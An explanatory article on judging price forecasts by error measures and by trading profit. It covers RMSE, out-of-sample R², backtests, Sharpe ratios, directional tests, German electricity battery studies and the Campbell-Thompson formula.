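# Judging price forecasts by trading profit: what profitability tests can and cannot show

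## Price forecasts, error measures and backtests

A price forecast is an estimate of what something, such as a share, a currency or a megawatt-hour of electricity, will cost at a later time. Economists, traders and machine-learning researchers judge their price forecasts in two main ways. They measure how far the forecasts were from the actual prices, or they calculate what a trader would have earned by acting on every forecast. The second method is called a profitability test.

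### Prices and returns

A forecaster can aim at the price itself or at the return, meaning the percentage change in the price from one period to the next. With $p_t$ for today's price and $p_{t+1}$ for tomorrow's, the return is

$$r_{t+1} = \frac{p_{t+1} - p_t}{p_t}.$$

Anyone who knows today's price can convert a price forecast into a return forecast, or the reverse. If a share costs 100 today, forecasting a price of 101 is the same as forecasting a return of 1%. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes from Duke University, explains that for one-step-ahead forecasts, predicting the next change is as good as predicting the next level, because the forecaster can add the change to the current level.

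A trader's profit depends only on the return. Someone who buys at 100 and sells at 101 makes 1%, and earns nothing extra for having known that the price would be near 100. Stating a forecast as a price instead of a return therefore adds nothing to what the forecaster knows, but it greatly changes how accurate the forecast looks.

### Forecast error, RMSE and MAE

The forecast error is the realised value minus the forecast. If $y_t$ is the realised value in period $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast of it, then $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$, and a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Most studies average the errors over $n$ periods as a root mean squared error (RMSE) or a mean absolute error (MAE):

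$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|.$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in the units of the thing forecast, and lower is better. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one day with a very large error raises the RMSE far more than the MAE. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, call the mean squared error by far the most common overall measure of accuracy.

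Take five invented daily forecasts of a share's return, in percent:

| Day | Forecast return | Realised return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| 5 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The squared errors add up to 0.55, so the RMSE is $\sqrt{0.55/5} \approx 0.33$, and the MAE is 0.30. Whether these errors are small depends on how much the share price moves, and so on the errors a forecaster with no skill would have made.

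### The no-change forecast

The usual stand-in for an unskilled forecaster is the no-change forecast, also called the naive or persistence forecast, which sets the next price equal to the current one. It therefore forecasts a return of zero every day, so its errors on the five days above equal the returns. Its RMSE is 0.42 and its MAE is 0.40, and the invented forecasts beat it on both.

Real price forecasts often fail to beat the no-change forecast, which predicts that the next price will equal the current one. Granger and Newbold (1974) observed that a random walk represents certain price series well, particularly in speculative markets. In a random walk, each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable step that averages zero. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that the no-change forecast is the best one possible for such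 a series, so a model that beats it in a test has done so by luck. According to the Duke University notes, the economic reason for this behavior is that if traders could predict the next move, speculators would already have bid the price up or down by that amount.

### Training data, test data and out-of-sample R²

A model can also look good because its builder tested it on the data used to fit it. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, calculate the size of this effect for a linear regression with $k$ estimated coefficients, $T$ observations and unpredictable noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1 - k/T)$ on the data used for fitting and about $\sigma^2(1 + k/T)$ on a new observation. With 20 coefficients and 100 observations, these are $0.8\sigma^2$ and $1.2\sigma^2$. Each added coefficient, even a useless one, lowers the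 first figure and raises the second.

Researchers therefore fit the model on training data and score it on separate test data. With prices, the test data should come later than the training data, since a trader cannot learn from the future. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) trained models of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, on about 3,840 trading days from January 2006 to September 2021, and tested them on the next 966, up to July 2025. They chose the models' settings on validation data held back from the last tenth of the training period. A common alternative, closer to how a trading firm works, is the rolling origin, in which the forecaster repeatedly predicts one step ahead and then adds the outcome to the available data, refitting the model from time to time.

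Out-of-sample R² puts the comparison with an unskilled forecaster into one number, using data that played no part in the fitting:

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - b_t)^2}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the realised return, $\hat{r}_t$ the model's forecast and $b_t$ the forecast of a simple benchmark. The value is positive if the model's total squared error is smaller than the benchmark's, 0 if the two are equal, and negative if the model's is larger. Against a benchmark that always forecasts zero return, the five invented forecasts score $1 - 0.55/0.90 = 0.39$, far more than real forecasts of returns achieve.

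Studies use different benchmarks, so readers should check the benchmark before comparing figures. Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008), which covers the US stock market as a whole, uses the average return up to the previous month. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), which covers individual stocks, uses zero because a single stock's average past return is a noisy guide. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) uses both, plus a benchmark built from the latest price.

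Even these benchmarks are hard to beat. In Campbell and Thompson's monthly data, which run to 2005, a regression on the earnings-price ratio beat the historical average. A regression on the dividend-price ratio did so only after they set its coefficient to zero whenever its sign contradicted theory. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) also compared standard predictors with the historical average. The dividend-price ratio was the only robust success, and the others scored below zero. Diebold (2015), in *Measuring Predictability*, explained that no value of R² marks a forecast as good, because some series are harder to predict than others. The best possible forecast of pure noise has an R² of zero.

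### Why a good fit to price levels proves little

Many studies report a different R², calculated on price levels with the average price over the whole record as the benchmark. This benchmark is very weak because it amounts to forecasting the same price every day for years, however far the actual price has moved from it.

Consider a random walk of 1,000 days whose daily steps have a standard deviation of 1. The errors of the no-change forecast are the steps themselves, so its mean squared error is 1. The price meanwhile wanders. Its mean squared distance from its own average is, over many such walks, about $1000/6 \approx 167$. The R² of "tomorrow equals today" is then roughly

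$$1 - \frac{1}{167} \approx 0.99.$$

This forecast is useless to a trader because it never gives a reason to buy or sell. That would still be true over 10,000 days, when its R² would typically exceed 0.999.

R² also does not distinguish useful forecasts from ruinous ones. Suppose the price steps follow a normal distribution, and a forecaster who always knows the direction of the next step sets each forecast 0.1 above or below the current price accordingly. Trading on those forecasts would be very profitable, and their R² is about 0.995. If the forecaster instead always picked the wrong direction, with the same 0.1 adjustment, every trade would lose money, but R² would still be about 0.993.

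Real prices behave in much the same way. *On R-squared and economic prediction*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, regressed the monthly level of the S&P 500 on its level a month earlier, for 1953 to 2013, and got an adjusted R² of 0.997. In Sitaula and Opitz's test period, the no-change forecast had a correlation of 0.9973 with the next day's index, missed it by 0.8% on average, and had an RMSE of 53.16 index points. They compared it with five linear regressions and two kinds of recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads a series in order, training each network design 30 times. No model beat the no-change forecast on average. The best design had an RMSE of 53.97 and a correlation of 0.9972, which would look excellent in a paper that omitted the no-change forecast.

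Charts mislead in the same way. The line of one-day-ahead no-change forecasts is the price line shifted one day to the right, and on a printed page the two nearly coincide. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the eye picks up the short horizontal distance between the curves, while the error is the vertical distance. Some researchers also smooth the test prices before scoring forecasts against them. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this lowers the reported RMSE by 10 to 20 index points without improving the forecasts of actual prices.

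### From a forecast to a backtest

A backtest is a simulation of a trading rule on past data. It runs through the same steps on each day of the record.

1. The forecaster predicts the next return, using only what was known at the time.
2. A trading rule, fixed in advance, turns the forecast into a decision.
3. The decision sets a position: how much of the asset the simulated trader holds. The position can be negative if the trader sells short, which means selling a borrowed share in the hope of buying it back more cheaply.
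4. The market moves, and the position times the realised return gives the gross return.
5. The simulation subtracts the costs of trading, which leaves the net return.
6. At the end of the record, the researcher condenses all the net returns into a summary statistic.

This can be applied to the five forecasts above with a rule that puts all the capital into the share when the forecast is positive and sells the same amount short when it is negative. In this example, trading costs 5 basis points (0.05%) of the value traded. Opening a position trades the capital once, and switching between long and short trades it twice.

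| Day | Position | Gross return (%) | Cost (%) | Net return (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.50 | 0.05 | +0.45 |
| 2 | +1 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.60 | 0.10 | +0.50 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5 | +1 | +0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |

The rule earned 0.80% before costs and 0.55% after them, while holding the share for the five days returned 0%. The rule used only the signs of the forecasts, so a forecast of +3% on the first day would have produced the same profit but a much larger RMSE.

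### Sharpe ratio and alpha

The obvious summary of a backtest is the total return, which compounds each day's gain or loss. The simple average of the returns can be badly misleading. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis (2019), in *High-performance stock index trading*, give the example of an asset that loses 99% and then doubles twice. Its average return is about 34% per period, but an investor who started with one euro has four cents left.

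Total return also leaves out risk. The most widely used measure that includes it is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. (The risk-free rate is what the money would earn in a safe asset such as short-term government debt.) For daily returns $r_t$ and a daily risk-free rate $r_f$, the annualised version is

$$\text{Sharpe} = \sqrt{252} \times \frac{\text{mean}(r_t - r_f)}{\text{sd}(r_t - r_f)},$$

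where 252 is the conventional number of trading days in a year. Conventions differ a little. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis, for instance, put the compound annual return in the numerator in place of the average, so ratios from two studies may not be strictly comparable. *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, also separates the ratio an investor expects from the historical ratio of returns already earned. A backtest supplies only the historical one. The five-day example, with a risk-free rate of zero, has an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 4.4, which would be spectacular over ten years and means next to nothing over a week.

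Alpha is the part of a strategy's return that its exposure to the market, and to any other known factors, does not explain. In the simplest case the researcher estimates it by regressing the strategy's returns on those of the market, $m_t$:

$$r_t - r_f = \alpha + \beta\,(m_t - r_f) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of each day's return that the other terms don't explain. Suppose a strategy earns on average 9% a year above the risk-free rate while the market earns 6% above it. If $\beta$ is 1.5, then $\alpha = 9 - 1.5 \times 6 = 0$. The trader could have earned the same average return without a forecast by borrowing to buy more of the index.

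### What a profit is evidence of

There is a good argument for judging price forecasts by the money they earn. Elliott and Timmermann define a good forecast as one that leads to low expected losses when somebody uses it to make decisions. Diebold and Lopez likewise hold that the right measure of accuracy depends on the user's own losses, which for a trader are financial. On this view RMSE is a convenient substitute for those losses, and it can rank forecasts differently than trading profit does.

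It is hard to judge a price forecast by the profit in a backtest, because the profit depends on more than the forecast. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis stress that profit depends on the prediction model and the trading strategy together, and that a change in either alters the result. Profit also depends on the costs the researcher assumed, the data the model had access to, the direction of the market in those years, the length of the record, and the number of other strategies the researcher had already tried.

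## Why the forecast with smaller errors can earn less

Traders rarely use all the information in a forecast. Choosing between buying and selling a share requires only the sign of the forecast return, and picking the ten best shares out of five hundred requires only their predicted ranking. A battery operator who buys electricity in the cheapest hour and sells it in the most expensive needs the shape of the daily price curve but not its level. RMSE and MAE include every error, even those that would not have changed a trading decision.

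### Two forecasters and four price changes

Suppose a price changes by +1, −1, +1 and −1 on four successive days. A trader follows each forecaster in turn, buying one unit when the forecaster predicts a rise and selling one unit short when the forecaster predicts a fall, and pays no trading costs.

| Forecaster | Forecast changes | RMSE | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 2 | +4 |
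| C | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 1.1 | −4 |
| No-change | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

C has smaller errors than B but gets the direction wrong every day, while B gets it right every day. The no-change forecast has the smallest RMSE of the three and never leads to a trade.

Expanding the square in the mean squared error (MSE) shows where the two scores part. With $r$ for the realised change, $f$ for the forecast and a bar for the average over the record,

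$$\text{MSE} = \overline{(r-f)^2} = \overline{r^2} - 2\,\overline{fr} + \overline{f^2}.$$

The term $\overline{r^2}$ is the same for every forecaster. The average product $\overline{fr}$ is what a trader would earn per day by taking a position equal to the forecast, and a higher value lowers the error. The term $\overline{f^2}$ depends only on the size of the forecasts, which does not matter to a trader who uses only their sign. The terms sum to 1 − 6 + 9 = 4 for B and 1 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 1.21 for C. B's large forecasts added 9 to the squared error, while getting the direction right subtracted only 6. C's forecasts were wrong about direction but so small that the error only slightly exceeds that of the no-change forecast.

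Lower error generally means higher profit if the forecasts are right on average, so that days with a forecast of 2% have an average return of 2%. Over a long record, $\overline{fr}$ then equals $\overline{f^2}$, and the MSE becomes $\overline{r^2} - \overline{f^2}$. Any reduction in the MSE is therefore an equal gain in average profit for a trader who bets in proportion to the forecast. A trader who uses only the sign earns the average of $|f|$, which usually, though not always, ranks these forecasters in the same order.

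Error and profit therefore conflict mostly when forecasts are biased or the wrong size. B's forecasts are three times too large, so a trader who noticed this could make them perfect by dividing them by three. Real models often overshoot too, though by less, because they have fitted some of the noise in their training data.

### Evidence from Treasury bills and hogs

Firms pay for professional economic forecasts, although a free naive model often does about as well by RMSE or MAE. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, argued that firms may be right to pay, because these error measures may have little to do with a forecast's profits. They compared the usual error measures with the profits from trading on forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills (short-term government debt) and found only a very weak relationship.

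Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, report that Leitch and Tanner found no significant correlation between profit and RMSE. The correlation was often positive, meaning forecasts with larger errors tended to earn more. Profit did correlate significantly with directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that get the direction of the change right. Leitch and Tanner suggested that, if their results are robust, least-squares regression may be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behavior, since it chooses coefficients to minimise squared errors.

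Four years later, in *Professional economic forecasts*, Leitch and Tanner (1995) used directional accuracy to judge forecasts of gross national product. Earlier evaluations had found the professionals little better than a no-change forecast. The professionals predicted direction better than the cheaper alternatives did, and directional accuracy had no systematic relationship with the error measures in the earlier studies. However, nobody trades gross national product, so the case for judging those forecasts by direction rests on an analogy with interest rates.

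Dorfman and McIntosh cite other studies from the period that found profit unrelated to forecast error. These studies covered forecasts of the money supply and of the federal funds rate, at which American banks lend to each other overnight.

Dorfman and McIntosh also tested which past score a trader should use to choose a forecaster. They collected quarterly forecasts of US hog prices for 1976 to 1992 from an economic model, a time-series model and a pair of experts at the University of Missouri. Each quarter from 1977 on, a simulated trader picked the source with the best score over the previous four quarters and bought or sold one futures contract based on its forecast. Picking by lowest MSE earned an average of $341 a quarter after costs, and picking by highest past profit earned $669. Picking by a score that combined past profit with its riskiness earned between $669 and $911, depending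 on how much the trader disliked risk.

The quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, so each average over 64 quarters has a standard error of about $260. A difference of $328 between two such averages may therefore be due to chance.

Chan (2002), in *Survey vs Market Expectations of Treasury Bill Yields*, reported an apparently even sharper conflict between accuracy and profit. The paper studied the average forecast of the analysts and economists who contribute to *Blue Chip Financial Forecasts*, an American newsletter, for horizons of one to eleven months. It got the direction of the Treasury bill yield right only 49% of the time, and its RMSE was larger than that of the no-change forecast at nearly every horizon. Yet trading Treasury bill futures on it was profitable, particularly at the longer horizons.

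The conflict mostly disappears when the forecasts are compared with the yield implied by the futures price rather than with today's yield. Someone who buys or sells a futures contract gains if the yield ends up on the side of the implied yield that they bet on. At eleven months the survey's RMSE was 1.63 percentage points, against 2.02 for the futures prices at the start of the month of publication. At one month the futures prices were more accurate, with 0.44 against 0.54. The survey was therefore more accurate than the futures prices at the long horizons, where trading on it was most profitable. The no-change forecast was more accurate still at eleven months, with 1.37, so a trader who bet that yields would stay where they were might also have made money.

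### The hit rate and the Pesaran-Timmermann test

Directional accuracy, also called hit rate, can be high without any skill. If a share rises on 60 days out of 100, a forecaster who predicts a rise every day is right 60% of the time.

The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published the standard test in 1992. It compares the hit rate $\hat P$ with the one expected from a forecaster who predicts rises just as often but scatters them at random over the record. If the price rose in a share $\hat P_y$ of the periods and the forecaster predicted a rise in a share $\hat P_x$, that expected hit rate is

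$$\hat P_* = \hat P_y \hat P_x + (1-\hat P_y)(1-\hat P_x),$$

and the test statistic is

$$S_n = \frac{\hat P - \hat P_*}{\sqrt{\hat V(\hat P) - \hat V(\hat P_*)}}.$$

The variances for a record of $n$ periods are $\hat V(\hat P) = \hat P_*(1-\hat P_*)/n$ and, leaving out a very small term,

$$\hat V(\hat P_*) \approx \frac{(2\hat P_y-1)^2 \hat P_x(1-\hat P_x) + (2\hat P_x-1)^2 \hat P_y(1-\hat P_y)}{n}.$$

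For a forecaster without skill, $S_n$ approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.64 about one time in twenty. If a price rose on 60 days out of 100 and a forecaster predicted a rise on 80 of the 100, the expected hit rate without skill is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. A hit rate of 60% gives $S_n \approx 1.0$, which is unremarkable, and one of 66% gives about 2.6, which is good evidence of skill.

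The test can rank forecasts in the opposite order from squared error. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a case study for university teachers, applies it to two artificial sets of 100 forecasts. The first set has a mean squared error of 11 and a test statistic of 0.75, while the second has a mean squared error of 44,558 and a statistic of 10.05. A trader who needs only the direction should prefer the second set, despite its much larger errors.

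The hit rate fails for a different reason, which is that it ignores the size of the moves. A trader who gains 0.1 on each of nine correct calls and loses 2 on the tenth has a hit rate of 90% and a net loss of 1.1. In general, if the average gain on a correct call is $G$ and the average loss on a wrong one is $L$, a trader with hit rate $h$ earns on average

$$hG - (1-h)L$$

per trade, and breaks even at $h = L/(G+L)$. With gains of 0.1 and losses of 2, that takes a hit rate of 95%. Strategies that amount to selling insurance against a crash have this pattern of many small gains and a rare large loss. The Pesaran-Timmermann test does not help here, since it also only counts hits.

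The same hit rate can also make money in one market and lose money in another. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated forecasters of corn and soybean futures for 1988. They used a random number generator to determine whether the forecaster was right on each of 250 trading days, and repeated the year 5,000 times for each hit rate. The simulated trader held one contract and paid $50 for each purchase and sale. At a hit rate of 55%, a trader who was almost indifferent to risk would have valued the year's trading at a loss of about $1,700 in corn and a gain of about $6,400 in soybeans. Soybean prices moved far more that year, so each correct forecast earned more relative to trading costs. A perfect forecaster would have made about $37,000 in corn and $120,000 in soybeans.

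Squared error and hit rate are still related. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, derived the relationship for forecasts with the lowest possible squared error, assuming that correct calls are no more likely on days with large moves than on days with small ones. For the S&P 500, a hit rate of 55% then corresponds to a squared error only about 0.55% below that of the no-change forecast. With an advantage that small, a little bad luck or slightly oversized forecasts are enough to give a forecaster with real directional skill a larger squared error than the no-change forecast.

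### German electricity prices and two batteries

In Germany's day-ahead electricity market, an auction around noon sets the prices for the following day. Until the end of September 2025 it set one price for each hour, and since then it has set one for each quarter of an hour. A battery operator has to choose the hours for charging and discharging before the auction, and so depends on price forecasts. A day of four hours is enough to show which of a forecast's errors matter to the operator:

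| Hour | Actual price | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | 55 | 65 | 45 |

Both forecasts miss by 10 in every hour, so each has an RMSE and an MAE of 10. Forecast X is 10 too high in every hour, so it has the right shape. An operator who follows it buys in hour 1 at 40, sells in hour 4 at 55 and earns 15, ignoring energy losses. An operator who follows Y buys in hour 2 at 50, sells in hour 3 at 45 and loses 5.

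Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, studied how often this happens with realistic forecasts. They built 192 forecasts of the German hourly prices for 2020 to 2024, using three types of model:

- ARX, a linear regression on recent prices, fuel prices, and forecasts of demand and renewable output;
- NARX, a small neural network with the same inputs;
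- LEAR, a linear regression that starts with many more inputs and drops those that do not help.

Each of the three types had eight specifications. Each specification produced eight forecasts, seven from fitting it on different lengths of past data, from 56 days to four years, and one from averaging those seven. This gives 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 forecasts.

Two simulated batteries then traded on every forecast, each completing one cycle of charging and discharging a day. Both stored the same amount of energy, but the fast battery could fill or empty itself in one hour and the slow one needed longer. In slides on the project, Lipiecki, Maciejowska and Uniejewski (2025) give the daily profit of the fast battery, in euros per megawatt-hour (MWh), as

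$$\pi = 0.97\,P_{\text{sell}} - \frac{P_{\text{buy}}}{0.98} - 23.26,$$

where the prices are the actual ones in the hours that the operator chose. The factors 0.97 and 0.98 account for energy lost in the battery, and 23.26 euros is the operating cost.

The paper includes a pair of forecasts that differ much as X and Y do. Both have an RMSE of 10 and an MAE of 9, but one earned 24.68 euros and the other 0.16. By the paper's measure, the forecast that earned more missed the cheapest and most expensive hours by 6.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for the other. But the prices in the hours it picked were within 0.91 euros of the best available, while the gap for the other forecast was 13.50 euros.

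To see which measures go with profit over all the forecasts, Maciejowska and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations. These compare only the order of the forecasts on each score, so a perfect error measure would get −1 (the lower the error, the higher the profit). They recalculated the correlations over every 365-day stretch of the test period and took the average:

| Measure | Fast battery | Slow battery |
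|---|---|---|
| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Dispersion of errors within the day | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Correlation of forecast and actual daily price shapes | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Distance in hours from the cheapest and dearest hours | −0.76 | −0.84 |
| Price gap at the chosen hours | −0.96 | −0.90 |

RMSE and MAE predicted profit poorly for both batteries. Among the LEAR forecasts, the correlation between MAE and the fast battery's profit was −0.002. The correlation of price shapes predicted profit much better. It is the correlation between the rankings of each day's 24 actual prices and 24 forecast prices, so a forecast that is 10 euros too high in every hour is not penalized for that error.

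The price gap had the strongest correlation with profit, but this is close to true by construction. The measure takes the actual price in the hour forecast to be cheapest minus the day's lowest price, and adds the day's highest price minus the actual price in the hour forecast to be most expensive. A fast battery without energy losses that traded in those two hours would earn exactly the day's price range minus the price gap, before operating costs. The day's price range is the same for all 192 forecasts, so for such a battery, a forecast with a smaller price gap would always earn more. The correlation falls short of −1 only because the battery in the study loses some energy and has to charge before it discharges. Maciejowska and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is closely related to lost profit. It is best seen as a simplified profitability test, while the shape correlation measures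 the forecast itself and happens to correlate with profit.

The link between shape correlation and profit was not stable, however. For the fast battery, the correlation between the two had dropped to 0.26 by the end of 2024, while the price gap's correlation with profit stayed above 0.90 in absolute value throughout. The MAE's correlation with profit was about −0.45 in the period that includes 2020 and moved between −0.24 and +0.12 in the last two years.

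In 2024 the fast battery earned 102.57 euros per MWh with the most profitable forecast and 83.38 with the least profitable. Perfect knowledge of the next day's prices would have brought 109.05, so even the least profitable forecast captured about three quarters of the possible profit. The NARX forecasts were the most accurate of the three types, but the battery earned about the same with them as with the others, or less. According to the slides, models that used the same coefficients for all 24 hours had larger errors than models fitted hour by hour for two of the three types, yet brought the highest profits for all three. The paper, however, describes the shared-coefficient models as both accurate and profitable.

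These figures come from the paper's first version, from November 2025. Maciejowska and colleagues published a revised version in *Energy Conversion and Management* in 2026, and its abstract describes the same 192 forecasts and the same conclusion about RMSE and MAE.

Accuracy can still matter to a battery operator despite the low correlations. All 192 forecasts came from competent models of three related types, so the correlations show only how closely RMSE tracks profit among such forecasts. If the pool had included forecasts with many times the RMSE, they would probably have earned much less and the correlation would have been stronger.

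### When the size of the error matters

Research on forecasting generally finds that error measures and economic measures disagree, according to a 2021 review cited by Serafin and Uniejewski (2024) in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*. But how much the two measures disagree depends on the decision, and for some decisions the size of each error does matter.

Lago, Marcjasz, De Schutter and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, argue that the MAE suits electricity trading better than the RMSE because costs and profits usually rise in proportion to the price. This fits a supplier that has promised its customers a fixed tariff based on a price forecast. The supplier loses 10 euros on each unit if the price turns out 10 euros higher than forecast, and 20 euros if it turns out 20 euros higher. The argument does not fit the battery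 operator, whose income is also proportional to prices but who loses money from an error only if it changes the choice of hours. For the fast battery, the MAE was no better than the RMSE at picking out profitable forecasts.

Even for batteries, a small change in the trading rule makes the size of the forecast matter. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) uses a rule under which the battery trades only on days when the forecast promises a large enough spread between two hours. The forecast spread is

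$$0.9\,\hat P_{\text{sell}} - \frac{\hat P_{\text{buy}}}{0.9},$$

where 0.9 is the efficiency of charging and of discharging, and the threshold is 50 euros. Under this rule a forecast can rank all 24 hours correctly and still do badly. If its daily curve is too flat, the battery stands idle on days when trading would have paid. The height of the curve, by contrast, still hardly matters. Raising every forecast price by 10 euros lowers the forecast spread by only about 2 euros.

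### Matching the measure to the decision

The obvious remedy is to choose an error measure that counts only the mistakes that cost the user money. Granger and Pesaran argued in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* for this kind of link between how a forecast is evaluated and the decision it serves.

For a trader who uses only the sign of the forecast, the matching measure is a directional loss:

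$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} |r_t| & \text{if the forecast has the wrong sign,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A trader who bought or sold one unit each time would earn, before costs,

$$\sum_t |r_t| - 2\sum_t \ell_t.$$

Profit equals the total size of the moves minus twice the directional loss. That total is the same for every forecaster, so ranking forecasts from lowest to highest directional loss also ranks them from highest to lowest profit. In the four-day example, the moves total 4. B has a loss of 0 and C a loss of 4, so their profits are 4 and −4. For the trader with the 90% hit rate, the moves total 2.9 and the loss is 2, so the profit is −1.1.

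This loss suits electricity price spreads well. A wind farm owner can sell tomorrow's output in the day-ahead auction or wait for the intraday market, where the same hours are traded closer to delivery. An owner who ignores risk needs to know only which price will be higher. Choosing the wrong market costs the owner the difference between the two prices.

Researchers can also train the model on such a loss, an approach known as decision-focused learning. The directional loss is hard to train on because a small change in the model's coefficients usually flips no signs and so leaves the loss unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no information about which way to adjust them. A common fix is to replace the sign with a smooth curve such as $\tanh(kf)$, which is close to −1 for clearly negative forecasts and close to +1 for clearly positive ones, and maximise the average of $\tanh(kf_t)\,r_t$.

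Maciejowska and colleagues suggest that their dispersion and shape measures could be used in the training loss for battery forecasts because they are smooth. But their shape measure is not smooth, because it is a correlation of rankings, which changes only when two hours swap places in a ranking. An ordinary correlation between the forecast and actual prices would avoid this problem.

They also list drawbacks of decision-focused learning. It needs much more computing, and some of its methods have earned less than conventional ones. Its forecasts can also be hard to interpret. A forecast that minimises squared error estimates the average price, and one that minimises absolute error estimates the median, but a forecast trained on profit may not correspond to anything a user would recognise as a price. The directional loss is an extreme case, since multiplying all of B's forecasts by a thousand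 would not change the loss.

The biggest obstacle in practice is that many firms buy their forecasts from outside suppliers and use them in several departments, such as power generation, trading and risk management, which lose money from different forecast errors. A gas plant that costs 57 euros per MWh to run should have stayed off throughout the four-hour day in the table. Managers relying on forecast X would have run it in hours 2 and 4, when X predicted prices of 60 and 65, and lost 7 and 2 euros per MWh. Forecast Y never rose above 55, so managers relying on it would have kept the plant off and lost nothing. A model trained on the battery's profits would favor X, even though X is the worse forecast for the plant.

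No single matched loss can serve both users. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, recommend using economic evaluation in addition to general-purpose scores that reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. A firm with both a battery and a gas plant would score each forecast once for general accuracy and then separately for each decision that depends on it.

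## What a return forecast's R² says about profit

An investor who weighs average return against risk uses the size of a return forecast as well as its sign, because a higher expected return justifies a larger position. Campbell and Thompson derived a formula that converts R² into profit for such an investor, and it implies that an R² well under 1% can be valuable. But the formula assumes that the investor knows the true relationship between the predictor and the return. Forecasters who have to estimate that relationship often have a negative out-of-sample R² and still make money.

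### The Campbell-Thompson formula

The excess return is the return above the risk-free rate. Suppose that it has three parts:

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run average, $x_t$ is a predictable part that averages zero and that the investor knows in advance, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is an unpredictable shock. With $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for the variances of the last two, the R² of the forecast $\mu + x_t$ and the Sharpe ratio of buying and holding the asset are

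$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad S = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}.$$

The investor wants the highest possible value of the average return minus $\gamma/2$ times its variance, where $\gamma$ measures risk aversion. The best share of capital to put into the asset is then its expected excess return divided by $\gamma$ times its variance. An investor who does not know $x_t$ holds the same share every month and earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$. An investor who knows $x_t$ holds $(\mu+x_t)/(\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$ and earns on average

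$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\mu^2+\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

The forecast has therefore replaced the squared Sharpe ratio $S^2$ with

$$S_*^2 = \frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.37, roughly that of US stocks since 1871, is $0.37/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.107$ a month, so $S^2$ is about 0.0114. A monthly R² of 0.5% raises $S^2$ to $(0.0114+0.005)/0.995 \approx 0.0165$, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.128 a month, or about 0.44 a year.

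Campbell and Thompson concluded that investors should compare R² with $S^2$, which is about 1.2% in their monthly data. Their forecast from the smoothed earnings-price ratio, which averages earnings over ten years, had an R² of 0.43%. That is about 36% of $S^2$, so using the forecast raises the investor's average excess return by about 36%, or 1.7 percentage points a year at a risk aversion of three. Part of this gain is compensation for taking larger positions, and the calculation leaves out trading costs.

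The formula is also a check on results that look too good. A monthly R² of 5% would more than double the market's Sharpe ratio, and Campbell and Thompson advise investors to suspect that such regressions are spurious. The length of the return period also matters, because $S^2$ grows in proportion to it. An R² of 0.5% on daily returns would imply an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.2, compared with 0.44 for the same R² on monthly returns.

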